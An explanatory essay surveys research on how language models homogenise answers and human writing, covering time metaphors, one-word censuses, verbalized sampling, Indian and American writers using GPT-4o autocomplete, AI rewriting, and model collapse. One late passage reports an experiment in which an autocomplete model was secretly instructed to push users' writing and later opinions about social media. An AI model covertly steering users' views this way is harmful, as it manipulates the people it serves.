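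When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

Jiang and colleagues call the river a Western-centric metaphor for time and warn that models which converge on it may push out other traditions' ways of describing time. They also fear that people's own writing will become more alike. Experiments with Indian and American writers test this more directly.

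### One dominant comparison and a tail

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 new metaphors for time from 15 models and had a language model record what each one compared time to, rather than relying on similarity scores. They used the same method on 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, from 43 of the models in the original project.

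| Comparison | Share of the 750 new answers | Share of the 2,150 original answers |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The percentages can add up to more than 100 because some answers contain several comparisons. In the new answers, a sculptor (18.4%) was more common than a weaver, and rarer comparisons included a glacier, a calligrapher and a candle. The answers therefore had one dominant metaphor and several uncommon ones. The two clusters came from a chart that reduced the long lists of numbers to two dimensions. Charts of this kind kept only 25% to 41% of the variation in the new data.

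Schaeffer and colleagues also tried eleven other topics, including love, food and the internet. Each model's answers were more alike for time than for any of these, so time was a favourable example for showing similarity.

The tail is thinner than the table suggests. In 132 of the 750 answers, the model offered a menu of several metaphors instead of choosing one, and most of these menus came from five of the 15 models. Of the 37 different comparisons in the data, 26 appeared only in menus. Schaeffer and colleagues summarise the variety as an effective number of comparisons,

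effective number = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

where *p* is the share of each comparison. Three equally common comparisons would give 3. The result was 6.23 for all the answers but only 1.86 for the 617 that committed to one metaphor, 85.1% of which used the river. Most users who ask for one metaphor will therefore get the river.

These rare comparisons aren't necessarily minority interpretations. Neither group checked whether any community traditionally describes time as a glacier or a calligrapher, and all the prompts were in English. The experiments show that models concentrate on one answer, but they don't show that the river displaced any particular culture's metaphor.

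### How similar is too similar?

Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity scores with scores for answers to unrelated requests. This is a weak comparison, because any two sensible metaphors for time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a business plan. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter one, with pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified these pairs once with a language model and once with software that groups answers by the numbers that represent them.

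| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, according to a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, according to grouping software | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported | 81% | 61% |

A score above 0.8 therefore doesn't prove that two answers share an idea. But pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the convergence remains under the stricter test. The figures in the last row come from a run that used a setting meant to increase variety, and the ordinary setting gave scores at least as high.

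Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. The count would be one if every model had its own distinct style of answer, and about 22 if the models were interchangeable. The average is hard to interpret without knowing what the count would be for 25 independent writers.

Neither group measured how varied people's metaphors are. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so a model that keeps using the metaphor may be reflecting what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts from paid online workers, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they discarded them.

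Jiang and colleagues don't appear to have published a separate reply. In October 2026 their paper was worded more cautiously than the passages Schaeffer and colleagues quote, and it seems to have been revised. The caption of the time chart now refers to "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", and the paper says that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline. The main text still mentions two primary visual clusters. It is unclear whether the re-analysis prompted these changes.

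### A comparison with people

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) used a simpler task, which makes a comparison with humans possible. It asked 105 language models for one-word answers to 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Answers count as the same only if the words match, apart from minor differences such as plurals, so no similarity threshold is needed. In 28 categories, one word made up at least 80% of all answers. Even when the request was just "Pick a word", 46% of answers were "serendipity".

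For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with an American survey from around 2004, in which students listed as many examples as they could. He used each student's first answer.

| Request | Answer | Students' first answers | Models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tree | Oak | 31% | 95% |
| A fruit | Orange | 14% | 0.4% |
| A vegetable | Tomato | 11% | 0.2% |
| An occupation | Doctor | 33% | 32% |
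| A country | United States | 66% | 0.2% |

The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the total for the models and 36% for the students. The comparison is imperfect because writing a list differs from giving one word, and some categories included only 44 of the models. But American students are a narrow group, and a broader one would probably have given more varied answers. This comparison is the best evidence here that models' answers are less varied than people's and don't merely repeat people's habits.

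One of the two exceptions was the request to name a country, where most students named their own. Students elsewhere would presumably have named theirs, so where people live accounts for much of the variety in human answers. Models have no home country, so they lack this source of variety. They mostly avoided naming the United States, although models often gave the American answer in Mor-Lan and colleagues' test of local facts.

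Parikh also looked at whether newer models are more alike, as they should be if the feared loop is tightening. He scored each answer in bits,

score = −log₂(share of other models' answers that match)

with a small adjustment for words that no other model gave. A word that makes up half of the other models' answers scores 1, and a word that makes up one in eight scores 3. Average scores ran from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional, but some recent Claude models became less so. There was no clear overall trend once Parikh separated small models from large ones. Where answers did become more conventional, the census can't show whether training on machine-written text was responsible.

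### Familiar text and preference training

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace part of the concentration in models' answers to the people who rate answers during post-training. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read. If raters give such text slightly higher marks, training will favour answers that were already common, even when other answers are just as good.

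The argument has five steps. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y* before this training, and π(*y*) the probability afterwards.

1. The raters' score for an answer is its real quality *u*(*y*) plus a bonus for familiarity, α log *p*(*y*). A larger α means a stronger preference for familiar text.
2. Training looks for the π that gives the highest average score, minus a penalty for moving away from *p*. The penalty is β times the average of log(π/*p*), so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.
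3. The best solution to this trade-off is π(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) × exp(score/β).
4. Substituting the score from step 1 turns the familiarity bonus into another power of *p*, which gives π(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(*u*(*y*)/β).
5. Among equally good answers, the quality term is the same for all and drops out. What remains is π(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

If α is above zero, γ is above one, and the common answers gain share. The formula is the same as in the invented example of a minority interpretation with a 20% share, with γ replacing *g*. If α and β are equal, γ is 2, so that example's odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 16 and the share falls to 5.9%. Common answers could gain share this way even if raters didn't dislike canjeero and only found bacon and eggs a little more familiar when the two answers were otherwise equally good.

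Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same question, and raters had judged them equally correct. Raters tended to find one answer more helpful than the other if a base model assigned it a higher probability. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

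These estimates are good evidence that raters favour typical text, but they don't establish the size of γ. Zhang and colleagues averaged the probabilities over the words in each answer, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Typical text may also be clearer, in which case raters were partly rewarding clarity, which is a real quality but separate from correctness.

### What the base model already preferred

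Variety also falls before models are trained on raters' preferences. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and preference training follows. Two studies used models whose developers had released a version from each stage. Zhang and colleagues scored the variety of Tülu 3's poems from 0% to 100%, and Parikh counted how often OLMo 3.1 gave the most common word among his 105 models.

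| Stage | Variety of Tülu 3's poems | OLMo 3.1's answers matching the most common word |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% | 23% |
| After example answers | 20.8% | 54% |
| After preference training | 10.8% | 58% |

For both the poems and the one-word answers, the largest change came during training on example answers. Preference training then halved the remaining variety of the poems but barely changed the one-word answers. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, gave Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests to models from the same two families and found a pattern closer to that of the one-word answers. Responses were already very similar after the first stage, and later stages made them only slightly more so.

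Fortier and colleagues argue that the preference is present even earlier, in the base model. They fine-tuned a small base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors was about time or used a river, but the fine-tuned model compared time to a river more often than to anything else. The 30 examples had taught it how to write a metaphor, and the preference for rivers apparently came from its original training.

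They then added one metaphor for each of five topics and asked the model about those topics 100 times.

- When the added comparison was already the model's favourite, it appeared in 48% to 92% of answers.
- When it was the model's sixth choice, it appeared in 1% to 12%.
- When it was an odd comparison with food, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't learn it. The river remained the favourite for time, at 48%.

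Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. This is too strong, because in another of their results the model learned the sandwich metaphor after seeing it five to seven times, in under 1% of the examples. A small amount of new material can therefore change which metaphor dominates, at least in a small model, but repeating a single metaphor only replaces one dominant metaphor with another.

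Base models also gave conventional answers when the prompt imitated an assistant. With a plain prompt, Llama's metaphors for time ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help", 87% of its answers compared time to a river. Two other base models compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of answers. This supports the claim that answers begin to concentrate on a few metaphors before post-training, though the pretraining data may include conversations with assistants.

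Parikh's results agree in part. He compared the probabilities that base models assign to the most common answers in each category, usually about six answers per category. The models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. But the base version of OLMo 3.1 never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts at "Pick a word". After training on example answers, it gave that word 14% of the time, and the share fell to 2% by the end of post-training. The example data include a machine-written tool for picking random words, which returned "serendipity" most often. Parikh didn't test whether removing those examples would change the result.

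Cases like this don't fit the familiarity formula, because raising probabilities to a power never changes their order. Fortier and colleagues also found that the most common comparison for a topic sometimes changed during post-training. The choice of examples probably explains some of these changes. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can make a model either more or less varied, depending on the model and the data. Most plausibly, the original training sets most of the preferences, the example answers make them dominant, and raters' taste for familiar text strengthens them further on some tasks.

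The favourite answer isn't simply the most common word. "Potato" is more common than "carrot" in English, but "carrot" made up 92% of the 828 answers to "Name a vegetable", while "potato" appeared four times. If models had chosen among their answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourites would have averaged 12% of answers instead of 63%. The favourites could still come from the training data, where "carrot" may appear more often than "potato" as an example of a vegetable. Parikh counted how common the words are, but not how often they occur together.

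### Asking for several answers

The remedy depends on whether rarer metaphors are missing from the model or just unlikely. If a model could produce only rivers and weavers, its developer would have to retrain it to add a third metaphor. If the model still gives rarer metaphors a low probability, a different request can bring them out. The company that runs a chatbot could also add such a request to its hidden instructions, so users wouldn't have to know about it.

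Jiang and colleagues tested one remedy that needs no retraining, a setting called min-p that changes how the software picks among likely words. Most answers stayed similar, and in the passages that Schaeffer and colleagues quote, Jiang and colleagues conclude that developers need to change the training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that human ratings never showed that min-p increases variety, so its failure is little evidence of whether other methods would work.

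The researchers tried five new wordings of the metaphor request, including one that told the model it was a poet who avoids clichés. With the strongest wordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the share of answers they couldn't classify roughly doubled, to between 39% and 45%. Rewording clearly made the most common idea less common, but it may not have added many new ones.

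Zhang and colleagues' method asks a model for several answers at once, each with an estimate of its probability. A user might ask for five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. A model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical one, but its typical response to a request for a range of jokes is a varied set. In one example, a model asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" kept writing about a woman called Elara who had left her partner. With Zhang and colleagues' method, it wrote about an email from a friend, the last star going out and a DJ who collapsed.

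The method increased measured variety by 1.6 to 2.1 times on poems, stories and jokes. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of poems 1.90 when the model wrote them one at a time and 2.39 with the new method. For jokes, the rating rose from 1.83 to 3.01.

Asking for several answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. A plain list of jokes scored 2.93, almost as high as the list with probabilities, although the gap was larger for poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with just asking for all the answers to a question and found that the method did about the same or worse. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked just for the answers and 87.2% when asked for them with probabilities.

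A more serious limit is that the method tries to recover how often answers appear in existing text, so cultural meanings that are rare on the web would still be rare in the model's answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked for US states, the probabilities the model gave closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. That is a big improvement on answering California and Texas over and over. Their prompt can also ask only for answers with a probability below 10%, which increases variety further.

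Asking for something unusual can produce another cliché. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit", they named 12 different fruits, compared with four for "a fruit". But 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan, which are ordinary fruits in much of South-East Asia. Models that don't give the most common answer also tend to give the same alternative. Of the condiments they named other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. Someone who asks for a different answer, or tries another company's assistant, may therefore get the same alternative as other users.

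### Which topics drop out

Counting different answers doesn't show whose ideas are missing. *Narrowing the Horizon* examined this by asking models for the "best" or "most promising" solution to climate change, words that people with different politics would interpret differently. It asked models from eight families 64 versions of the question, 50 times each, and sorted the solutions they mentioned into 48 topics. It then compared base models with their post-trained versions.

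Renewable energy gained the most, with odds of appearing about 45 times higher in large post-trained models than in the smaller base models. An increase of that size would raise a topic from 10% of answers to 83%. Social and political change, alternatives to the current economic system, and nuclear power became much less common, although nuclear power was common in the answers of four recent commercial models.

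A second test on poverty and homelessness also found less variety after post-training. Proposals for retraining workers and a universal basic income became more common, while proposals for reforming renting and pensions became less common. The increase for basic income suggests that post-training doesn't simply remove radical proposals.

Some topics may have been lost because post-trained models gave shorter answers. The prompts usually asked for one sentence, and base models often wrote long ones that mentioned several kinds of change, while post-trained models named one or two technical measures. Because the comparison is with base models, it doesn't show how far the post-trained models' answers differ from what people or climate researchers would say.

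When the four commercial models brainstormed a wide range of solutions before answering, they mentioned renewable energy a little less uniformly. They still rarely mentioned social and economic change, and they mentioned clean transport less often. ClimateGPT, a model specially trained on climate questions, stayed closest to the base models' mix of topics, but it also neglected alternative economic systems.

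## Indian and American writers using AI suggestions

Language models often give similar answers to the same request, but people can ignore or rewrite those answers before publishing. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested what people do. They asked Indians and Americans to write about subjects such as food and festivals, and gave some of them an AI tool that offered to finish their sentences. Most of the Indians kept their own subjects but accepted much of the tool's wording.

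### Four short texts

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Every participant had lived in the same country since birth. Each wrote four texts in English of at least 50 words. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly gave the tool to 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, and the rest wrote without it.

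The tool ran on GPT-4o. When a writer paused for a tenth of a second, it fetched a continuation of up to ten words, which appeared in grey about half a second later. The writer could press Tab to accept it or keep typing to dismiss it. The model was given the topic but not the writer's country. It usually suggested Western examples at first and switched to Indian ones once the text contained something Indian.

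The first food the AI suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. For Indian writers, the first public figure it suggested was almost always Western and never the person they ended up writing about.

These suggestions had little visible effect on the Indians' choice of subject. Three of the 36 with the tool chose sushi, compared with none of the 24 without it. Christmas was chosen by 14% of those with the tool and 12.5% of those without it. Agarwal and colleagues report that 44% of the Indians with the tool chose an Indian public figure, compared with 54% of those without it, but the 44% appears to be a mistake. The Indian names listed in their appendix account for 23 of the 36 people, or 64%. The reported 44% corresponds to 16 people, which is also the number of different Indian names on the list.

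### Diwali and biryani

The researchers also read the Indian writers' texts and compared pairs on the same subject, two of which show the kind of difference they noticed.

| Subject | Written without suggestions | Written with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Diwali, the festival of lights | The family worships the goddess Lakshmi, lights earthen lamps, worships cows, and enjoys firecrackers and sweets for at least four days | The family cleans or paints the house, lights lamps and fireworks, wears new clothes and exchanges gifts in a time of "happiness and warmth" |
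| Biryani, a rice dish | The writer cooks it in the Malabar style with nutmeg, serves it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney, and credits the Mughals with bringing it to India | The writer loves its "rich flavors and spices", aromatic rice and tender meat, and also likes the Hyderabadi version |

The second Diwali text is accurate, but it leaves out the goddess, and much of the rest would also fit Christmas. It says that Diwali is India's biggest festival and mentions "traditional Indian breakfast items" without naming any. An Indian reader would not need to be told the first and would probably want to know which items were eaten. The second biryani text includes the question "which is your favorite type of biryani?" followed by an answer, as if the writer had accepted a question from the tool and replied to it.

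Different people wrote the two texts in each pair, so the table doesn't show how one person's writing changed. The examples make a loss of detail plausible, but Agarwal and colleagues chose them and don't report how many texts lost such details. They write that firecrackers were absent from the Diwali texts written with AI, although their own example mentions fireworks. Their appendix also includes a text written with AI about Ugadi, a new year festival in southern India, that still describes morning prayers and a special dish offered to the household's deities before anyone eats it.

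### How a suggestion gets into a text

A suggestion appears when the writer pauses, often before they have settled on their own words. The writer of the second Diwali text had already chosen the festival and typed "My favorite festival is Di" when the tool completed the name and added "because of", which began the explanation.

A writer can accept a ten-word suggestion with one keystroke. Ignoring it is also easy, but the writer then has to think of a phrase and type it. Correcting it takes the most work, because the writer has to read it, notice what is wrong, delete part of it and type a replacement. A phrase such as "rich flavors" isn't wrong, so a writer in a hurry has little reason to replace it with nutmeg and date chutney.

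The suggested wording also tends to describe the culture from an outsider's perspective. A model trained mostly on text for international readers will describe Diwali as if explaining it to a stranger. Once the writer accepts such a phrase, the model bases its next suggestion partly on it. This can also help the writer, because an Indian detail near the beginning makes later suggestions more Indian.

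The typing records fit this account. Participants accepted only 1,476 of 12,015 suggestions and dismissed most of the others within half a second, probably without reading them. But they still accepted nearly six per text, and these supplied 53% of the average Indian text and 42% of the average American one. The acceptance rate rose from 9% in the first third of a text to 16% in the last third.

The experiment compared the whole tool with no tool, so it can't show how much each of these steps matters. Holding back suggestions until the writer had finished a draft would test how much timing matters. Agarwal and colleagues propose a different change, in which users give the tool samples of their writing or some cultural background before it suggests anything.

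### How alike the texts became

The researchers compared every Indian text with every American text on the same topic, using the kind of similarity score that Jiang and colleagues applied to metaphors. The average similarity was 0.48 when neither group had AI suggestions and 0.54 when both did. Texts also became more alike within each country.

A rise in similarity doesn't show which group moved towards the other, and both could have moved towards the tool, so the researchers also compared texts when only one group had used it. They expressed the change as an effect size, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Indians who used the tool moved closer to unaided Americans by 0.22, and Americans who used it moved closer to unaided Indians by 0.12. The larger shift among Indians supports the claim that the tool pulls writing towards American norms, but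 both effects are small, and the Indians had also accepted more of the tool's text. The statistical tests also overstate the certainty of these results, because they treated 6,960 pairs of texts as separate observations when the pairs came from only 118 people.

A second test measured whether a program could still tell the Indian and American writers apart. It guessed the writer's country correctly for 90.6% of texts written without the tool and 83.5% of those written with it. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, little better than the 55% it would get by guessing "Indian" every time. The emails didn't mention festivals or dishes, so missing cultural references can't explain this drop. But many people want a standard phrase when asking a boss for leave, and the tool often suggested ones such as "finds you well", so the convergence was clearest in the texts where it probably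 did the least harm.

Correcting the Indians' English doesn't seem to explain the convergence, because grammatical errors fell by similar amounts in both groups. The Indians' texts repeated words more often than the Americans' texts without the tool, but this difference disappeared with it. Individual Indian texts therefore became more varied while the two groups' writing became more alike, so measuring variety within single texts would have missed the homogenisation.

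### Who saved more time

The average Indian text took 278 seconds to write without AI suggestions and 180 with them, a saving of 35%. For Americans the time fell from 232 seconds to 161, or about 30%. The difference between these savings could easily be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues state in their summary that Americans gained more efficiency from the tool, but these times don't show that.

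The claim rests on another measure,

gain per suggestion = words written per second / number of suggestions accepted

which was lower for Indians. This formula divides a person's whole writing speed by the number of suggestions, including the speed they would have had without any. Suppose two people both write one word per second. If one accepts two suggestions and the other five, their scores are 0.5 and 0.2, although they finished equally fast. Indians accepted more suggestions, so they would tend to score lower even if each suggestion helped them just as much.

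The researchers also report that Indians edited suggestions in 63.5% of their texts, compared with 59.4% for Americans, but this gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the two figures. The evidence that the tool served Indians worse is therefore weak, even though its first suggestions clearly suited them less.

### What rewriting removes

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) looked for homogenisation on a much larger scale, in more than 880,000 texts. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* combines an experiment on models with a correlational study of what people published. The final version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026.

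The researchers took 1,000 stories from Reddit and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before the release of ChatGPT. They had three models, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro, rephrase each text or correct its grammar. They then scored each version for the complexity of its writing and compared the variance of the scores, which measures how widely the texts differ from the average. Rewriting reduced the variance by 21% to 50%, according to the paper's summary. It fell most when Llama rephrased the stories, but the variance of the abstracts rose by 23% when Llama corrected their syntax and grammar.

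This is good evidence of how the models change a collection of texts, since the rewriting is the only difference between the two versions. But no writer chose, rejected or edited the results. People who keep only some of the changes would presumably lose less variety.

The correlational part covers about 778,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 onwards. In all three collections, the variance of writing complexity declined after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among the abstracts, it was already falling and then fell faster. The share of text that detection software attributed to AI helped predict later falls in variance for the abstracts and Reddit stories, but not for the news articles. The prediction for Reddit used the previous 20 months, although only two years of data followed the release. Changes in who posts on Reddit, or in what editors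 accept, could also have contributed. These trends are consistent with the experiment, but the fall of 21% to 50% applies only to the experiment.

Another experiment, by Sourati and colleagues, is closer to the question of cultural expression. They collected texts by people whose traits, such as age, political party and personality, were known. Programs that guessed these traits did about six percentage points worse after a model had rewritten the texts. Their mistakes leaned toward guessing that the writers were older, male or Democrats. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), negative words still indicated a more anxious personality after the rewriting, but words about friends no longer indicated that the writer valued loyalty.

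The researchers say that rewriting preserved the texts' meaning, because 87% of the rewritten versions had a similarity score above 0.95 with the original. But a text can lose a small detail and still score high, and replacing "Lakshmi" with "a goddess" might barely change the score. Writing complexity is a matter of style, so a fall in its variance shows that sentences became more uniform, but not that any interpretation became rarer.

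A 2026 meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer combined 19 other experiments on people working with AI and also found an increase in similarity, though a small one, according to Lee (2026) in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*.

### One shared model or many personal ones

None of these experiments followed writers for long enough to see where repeated use leads. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, addressed this with a mathematical model published in July 2026. It describes a writer's style as a set of shares, such as how often the writer uses certain words or constructions. At each step the style changes according to

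next style = (1 − α) × current style + α × [(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × AI's style]

where α is how quickly the writer adapts and λ is how strongly they conform to the AI. Both lie between 0 and 1. The style stops changing when it equals the part in square brackets. In the long run, α therefore makes no difference, and writers end up between their own preference and the AI's style. They all reach the same style only if they conform completely (λ = 1) or preferred the same style to begin with.

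The AI's style can also change if its developer retrains it on what people write. A personal version can learn partly from its own user, with a share ρ of the new material coming from that user and the rest from everybody. If all writers conform equally, the long-run gap between any two of them is

- (1 − λ) × their original gap, with one shared AI
- (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ) × their original gap, with personal AIs

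Suppose Asha likes to name a ritual in 80% of her sentences about festivals, and Ben likes to in 20%. The AI initially does so in 10%, and λ is one half. When the developer retrains the AI, nine writers like Ben contribute for every one like Asha.

| Assistance | Asha | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Shared AI that never changes | 45% | 15% | 30 points |
| Shared AI, retrained on everyone | 53% | 23% | 30 points |
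| Personal AIs, two-thirds own material | 66.5% | 21.5% | 45 points |
| Personal AIs, own material only | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

Retraining a shared AI on everyone's writing changes the common style but doesn't widen the gap between writers. Here it helps Asha, because even writers like Ben name rituals more often than the original AI did. It would hurt her if the original AI had named rituals more often than the average writer. Personal AIs keep people's writing more distinct, and the effect grows as more of the material comes from the user. In a simulation with 100 writers, Thejaswi and colleagues' measure of diversity rose from 0.057 with no personal material to 0.171 with only personal material.

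Personalisation works this well partly because a writer's preferred style never changes in the model. However long Asha uses the AI, she still feels some pull towards naming the ritual, and she would return to 80% if she stopped using it. The earlier invented calculation similarly assumed that people keep their practice whatever AI models produce. If using the AI also changed her preference, a personalised version would learn from the changed writing and could preserve the wrong habit. The parameters are also not estimated from real writers, so the formulas show what follows from each kind of AI but not how much people will converge.

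### The wish to stand out

People may resist a common style because they don't want to sound like everybody else. Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, argues that new local cultures keep forming even as globalisation reduces some large-scale measures of variety, such as the number of languages. 刘 (2026) describes his argument in *AI与人*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* about a *Nature* report. The article adds that people want to be distinctive, and more so when they fear that readers will mistake their words for a machine's.

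Writers can avoid only the AI habits they know about, and the history of the word "delve" gives some support to this. According to *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), the word's frequency in scholarly databases rose by more than 1,500% between 2022 and 2024. Its use fell after researchers and online communities identified it as a sign of ChatGPT. Some people also reported on social media that they had stopped using dashes for the same reason. But less notorious words that ChatGPT favours, such as "significant", continued to spread. Few people would recognise "family gatherings" as a sign of AI, so writers are unlikely to avoid it for that reason.

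Mezeklieva, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, tested how long such avoidance can last. Participants worked in chains, each editing a news article and passing the result to the next person. They tried to make the text sound more human than the output of a simulated AI, which had supposedly learned the earlier participants' tricks. In every chain, people kept finding changes that they thought made the text more human. Yet the vocabulary became steadily less varied, because people simplified the text instead of inventing new expressions.

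Thejaswi and colleagues' model suggests another limit. In a second version, writers choose how much to conform. They gain *b* from sounding like the AI, because readers find such prose clear and polished, lose *c* from abandoning their own style, and gain θ from differing from one another. If these values are the same for everyone and *b* is more than twice θ,

- each writer chooses λ = (*b* − θ) / (*b* − θ + *c*)
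- the group would do best with λ = (*b* − 2θ) / (*b* − 2θ + *c*)

With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and θ = 1, writers conform by two-thirds, although one half would be best for the group. Each writer's unusual style also makes the others' styles stand out, but writers don't take this benefit into account. Nobody conforms if θ is at least as large as *b*, so a wish to be distinctive prevents convergence only if it is at least as strong as the rewards of a standard style. An Indian employee asking a boss for leave may have little wish to be distinctive, while a novelist may have a lot.

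Sourati predicts in an article from the University of Southern California's Dornsife College that even people who don't use AI will feel they should write like those who do, because that style will seem more credible. He has not measured whether this happens.

Acerbi's argument is about overall variety, which can remain stable while particular traditions disappear. New slang or online subcultures would not replace a regional way of celebrating Diwali for the people who had lost it.

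### After the tool is switched off

The Indians who used Agarwal and colleagues' tool spent about 12 minutes on their four texts. Nobody asked them to write again without it, so the experiment can't show whether using it changed how they would later describe Diwali. With more practice, they might have learned to ignore suggestions that didn't suit them, or come to rely on the suggestions more. Other Indians might respond differently, since 85% of the Indian participants had a university degree and all of them used an English-language website for paid work.

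Some evidence suggests that AI's influence can outlast a session. In an experiment that 刘 describes, researchers secretly instructed an autocomplete model to favour or oppose social media. The suggestions affected what people wrote, and a survey found an effect on their opinions several weeks later. This makes a lasting effect on writing habits more plausible, although the survey measured opinions about social media rather than writing habits.

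Speech gives a different kind of evidence, because people usually talk without a tool completing their sentences. Mezeklieva cites research by Yakura and colleagues, who found that after ChatGPT's release, words it uses especially often became 25% to 50% more common each year in unscripted conversations and academic talks. People may have picked up these words from AI or from one another, and the trend doesn't show which. The words are also general vocabulary, so their spread doesn't show that people stopped using any cultural expression.

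A direct test would have people write about their festivals without help, use AI suggestions for several months, and then write without help again. Researchers would compare them with a group that never had the tool. Thejaswi and colleagues also call for studies that follow writers over time. To detect cultural loss, researchers would have to ask separately what the families do at Diwali, because someone can leave Lakshmi out of a paragraph and still worship her at home.

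## Models trained on the output of earlier models

If Indian writers publish descriptions of Diwali that leave out Lakshmi, and a developer trains the next model on them, that model will probably mention her less often. A meaning can also disappear by chance when developers repeatedly train models on earlier models' output. Researchers call this loss of variety model collapse, and it begins with the rarest items. They have produced it many times in small models, but the conditions differed in important ways from those in which companies train large models.

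### How rare meanings drop out by chance

Suppose a meaning makes up a share *p* of everything a model writes, and a developer trains the next model on *n* pieces of that output. Each piece lacks the meaning with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them lack it is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a meaning appears in 0.1% of a model's output, a sample of 1,000 pieces should contain it once on average, but there is about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that the sample doesn't contain it at all. If the next model is trained only on a sample without the meaning, it can't produce it, and neither can later models unless data from another source reintroduces it.

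A meaning that survives one round runs the same risk of being lost in the next. The figures in the table apply if each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in 1,000 pieces from the model before it.

| Share at the start | Expected appearances in the first 1,000 pieces | Chance it is gone after one round | Chance it is gone after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | Less than 0.01% | About 18% |
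| 0.1% | 1 | 37% | About 84% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% | About 98% |

These models have no bias against rare meanings. In the earlier invented example, where *g* set how strongly a model favours the common interpretation, their *g* would be 1. If a meaning starts with a 0.1% share, its average share across many such chains of models stays at 0.1%, because it happens to become more common in a few of them. But every chain eventually settles on a single meaning, and the chance that it will be this one is one in a thousand.

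More data greatly reduces the risk of losing a meaning. In a collection of a million pieces, a meaning with a 0.1% share appears about 1,000 times, and the chance of losing it in one round is negligible. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) calculates that if large models come close to ideal learners, relatively frequent words and phrases may survive a very large number of rounds. A custom described on only three web pages lacks this protection, however large the rest of the collection is.

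### The experiments that made collapse famous

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the tail of the data distribution, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. They attribute collapse to chance, to models too simple to represent their data, and to training procedures that fail to find the best fit.

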